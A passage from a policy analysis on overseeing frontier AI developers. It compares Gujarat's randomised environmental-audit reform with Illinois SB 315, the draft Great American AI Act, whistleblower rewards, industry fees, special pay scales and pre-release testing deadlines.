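The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose from 57 percent by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but it rarely did so to plants that were slightly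 over, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the pollution effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, though they had good reason to think those readings were real. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

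The trial also cannot show which part of the reform mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the parts probably depend on one another. Auditors assigned at random could still skip the work if no one repeated their measurements, and repeat measurements alone would still leave them wanting a reputation for leniency.

### Audits of AI developers

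Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

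The Illinois law bans payments that depend on an audit's results, so a developer can't refuse to pay for a bad report, as a plant in Gujarat could. It also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another one the next year, and nobody has to repeat any of the auditor's checks. Unlike Gujarat's old rules, the law also sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client.

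The auditor checks only whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own published safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Developers must give auditors the material they reasonably need but can forbid them to take notes or copies, which would make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

Accurate audits may also change little if the penalties are small. In Gujarat, honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator could shut a plant down. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

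The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would regulate auditors more tightly. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any who lacked independence or used outdated methods. Auditors would also judge whether a developer's safety plan reduces catastrophic risk enough, which the Illinois law does not require. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that audits would take place at least twice a year, with extra audits at the request of CAISI's director. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

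Developers would still hire their own auditors, and licensed firms could compete to be the most lenient. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited, so they would have less to lose from a careless audit. The Cato Institute reports that the draft funds government staff to validate audit results, so CAISI's own experts could counteract these incentives. That is the closest any of the US audit plans comes to Gujarat's repeat measurements, and it would suit a small agency. If five developers each had two audits a year, CAISI could match Gujarat's rate by repeating two of the ten, provided nobody knew in advance which two.

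The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay for the system with industry fees. Companies would not choose their own auditors, which would remove the main conflict of interest. But the fees would be optional, and companies that expect an honest audit to hurt them would have the strongest reason not to join.

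| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers, who repeat a fifth of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody has to |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | CAISI |
| Clearinghouse proposal | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The government |

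The Gujarat reform would be hard to copy exactly. A second engineer can measure the same smoke, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough. A bonus for accuracy would therefore need a measurable basis, such as the number of planted flaws each auditor found. Yearly reassignment would also waste effort, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

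There may not be enough auditors either. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that hardly anyone outside the companies is qualified to audit frontier AI. Private auditors are most useful when a government has too many firms to check. With about five frontier developers, Khan suggests, it might be quicker for the government to do the assessments itself, and easier to keep them independent. This would solve the conflict of interest, but the government would still need to hire some of the same scarce experts.

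Illinois may soon lose its audits, because the federal draft would for three years override state laws aimed at AI development. In July 2026, House members introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which also includes audits (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). OpenAI supports that bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before a federal system works, there will be a period with neither.

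### Whistleblowers

Employees can help close an expertise gap because they already know how the product works and what their managers have said about it. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with exposing about 17 percent, auditors with about 10 percent and the SEC with about 7 percent.

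Money seems to encourage employees to speak up. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and healthcare companies receive a lot of government money. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not be the only reason. But employees who speak up risk their careers. Of those whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

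Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. In a 2018 study, Andrew Call and colleagues found that enforcement cases involving whistleblowers began sooner and led to larger penalties. This may be partly because employees speak up about the worst frauds. In 2022, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee made a better comparison, between companies where the federal rewards were new and companies where employees could already earn rewards under state law. Accounting fraud became less likely in the first group relative to the second. The test is imperfect because researchers can't observe every fraud, but it suggests that rewards deter misconduct as well as expose it.

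The AI laws in California and Illinois protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial" danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. The Illinois law has very similar terms, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its internal reporting duties are stronger.

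These protections have gaps. They don't cover an engineer who builds models and discovers a danger by chance, although more general whistleblower laws may apply. They protect reports to state or federal authorities, to managers and to colleagues who can deal with the problem, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Many worries about AI are also too uncertain for an employee to be sure that they count as a specific danger.

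Rewarding whistleblowers as the SEC does would not change much under the current penalties. If Illinois paid whistleblowers 30 percent of the penalty, a first violation would earn them at most $300,000. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than three times that in a year, and an employee who speaks up may never work at one of those companies again. Protection against retaliation could be worth more. The draft Great American AI Act would give employees and contractors who suffer retaliation their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other harm.

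Someone must also be able to judge what a whistleblower reports. In Illinois, reports can go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, neither of which specializes in AI. An understaffed agency can still benefit, because it can use a good tip to decide where to inspect. The other Gujarat trial suggested that well-chosen inspections achieve far more than random ones.

### Industry fees

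Fees address a shortage of overseers by giving an agency money that grows with its workload. The FDA's user fees are the best precedent, and they probably sped up drug reviews by paying for more reviewers. Nobody has shown that the fees made drugs safer, so they are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, which measured how its reform affected pollution.

From 2027, large AI developers in Illinois must share the state's costs of administering SB 315. The agency estimates the cost for the year, adds any earlier deficit and divides the total among the companies. This protects the agency's budget if one company threatens to stop paying, because the others would have to cover the difference. But the fees cover only the cost of running the law, and private auditors do most of the technical checking under it, so the fees are unlikely to pay for a large team of AI testers.

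The penalties for ignoring the scheme are also small. A developer that fails to file the annual statement that goes with the fee faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about six hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to developers and auditors. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimated that an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. At the lowest running cost, three years of the proposed funding would leave $99 million for setup, so even the cheapest version would need fees or other money.

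The use of a fee matters as much as its size. The FDA learned this when it could not spend its fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. Like drug companies, AI developers would have more reason to pay for fast tests before release than for staff who investigate incidents.

### Special pay scales

Higher pay is meant to narrow an expertise gap and slow departures to industry. In 1989 Congress let the FDIC and other bank regulators set salaries outside the normal civil service scale. It gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002, after about a third of the agency's staff left between 1998 and 2000.

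It's hard to tell how much this helped. The technology stock crash reduced hiring on Wall Street shortly before the SEC's pay rose, so fewer people would probably have left anyway. Even with the special scale, the FDIC was short of examiners in New York before Signature Bank failed. The shortage might have been worse on ordinary pay, but there's no comparison group to measure the difference.

Better pay does not necessarily make overseers more honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials were reasonably likely to be audited. This fits a 1974 argument by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler that higher wages make officials less corrupt if someone supervises them.

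The Great American AI Act draft would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal scale, much as the UK's AI Security Institute does with its allowances. But CAISI could not match industry pay, because 100 testers at $1 million each would use up its whole $100 million budget. Paying them $300,000 each would leave $70 million for computing and other staff, but the testers would earn less than a third of what industry could offer them.

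Khan expects specialist salaries and secure facilities to strain the budget more than computing, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. Computing could still take a large share, since the AI Security Institute warns that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking abilities. Khan also notes that anyone qualified will probably have worked at a frontier developer, so the centre would need rules to keep new recruits away from their former employers' models. Limits on the jobs staff can take after they leave would probably help less, since researchers have estimated that such limits have small effects.

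### Tests before release

A legal requirement to test models before release would give overseers access without relying on a company's goodwill. It might also make up for a shortage of testers, depending on what happens when they run out of time.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, separate from the draft bill in Congress. Khan analyses the blueprint clause by clause. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, once it had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

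The clause would make a small shortage of testers matter a great deal. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year at random times, the deadline is 30 days, and each review takes one team the full 30 days. A model that arrives while every team is busy would go out untested. With four teams, about one model a year would go out untested. With three teams, about three would, and with two teams, about seven.

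Two teams could complete 24 reviews a year if the work arrived evenly, which is more than the 20 models would need. If models had to wait, the teams would eventually test them all, but under OpenAI's rule they would miss a third, mostly when several developers launched at once and had the strongest reasons to hurry. They could avoid some of the misses by spending less time on each model, but they would risk the kind of rushed decisions that researchers suspected at the FDA.

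A developer could also gain by answering questions slowly, since the delay would use up the testers' time. Congress could prevent this by pausing the testing period while CAISI waits for an answer.

The case for the clause is reasonable. Without it, an underfunded agency could hold up a useful model for months, and a hostile government could cut the agency's funding to keep models off the market. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But the other safeguards in the blueprint are weakest when testers are overloaded, because a developer can't publish the findings of an unfinished review, and liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo the damage.

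Khan proposes either linking CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it must complete or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In the example, another 30 days would let the two teams test most of the models they would otherwise miss. An extension would also make developers share the burden of the shortage, giving them a reason to support hiring more testers.
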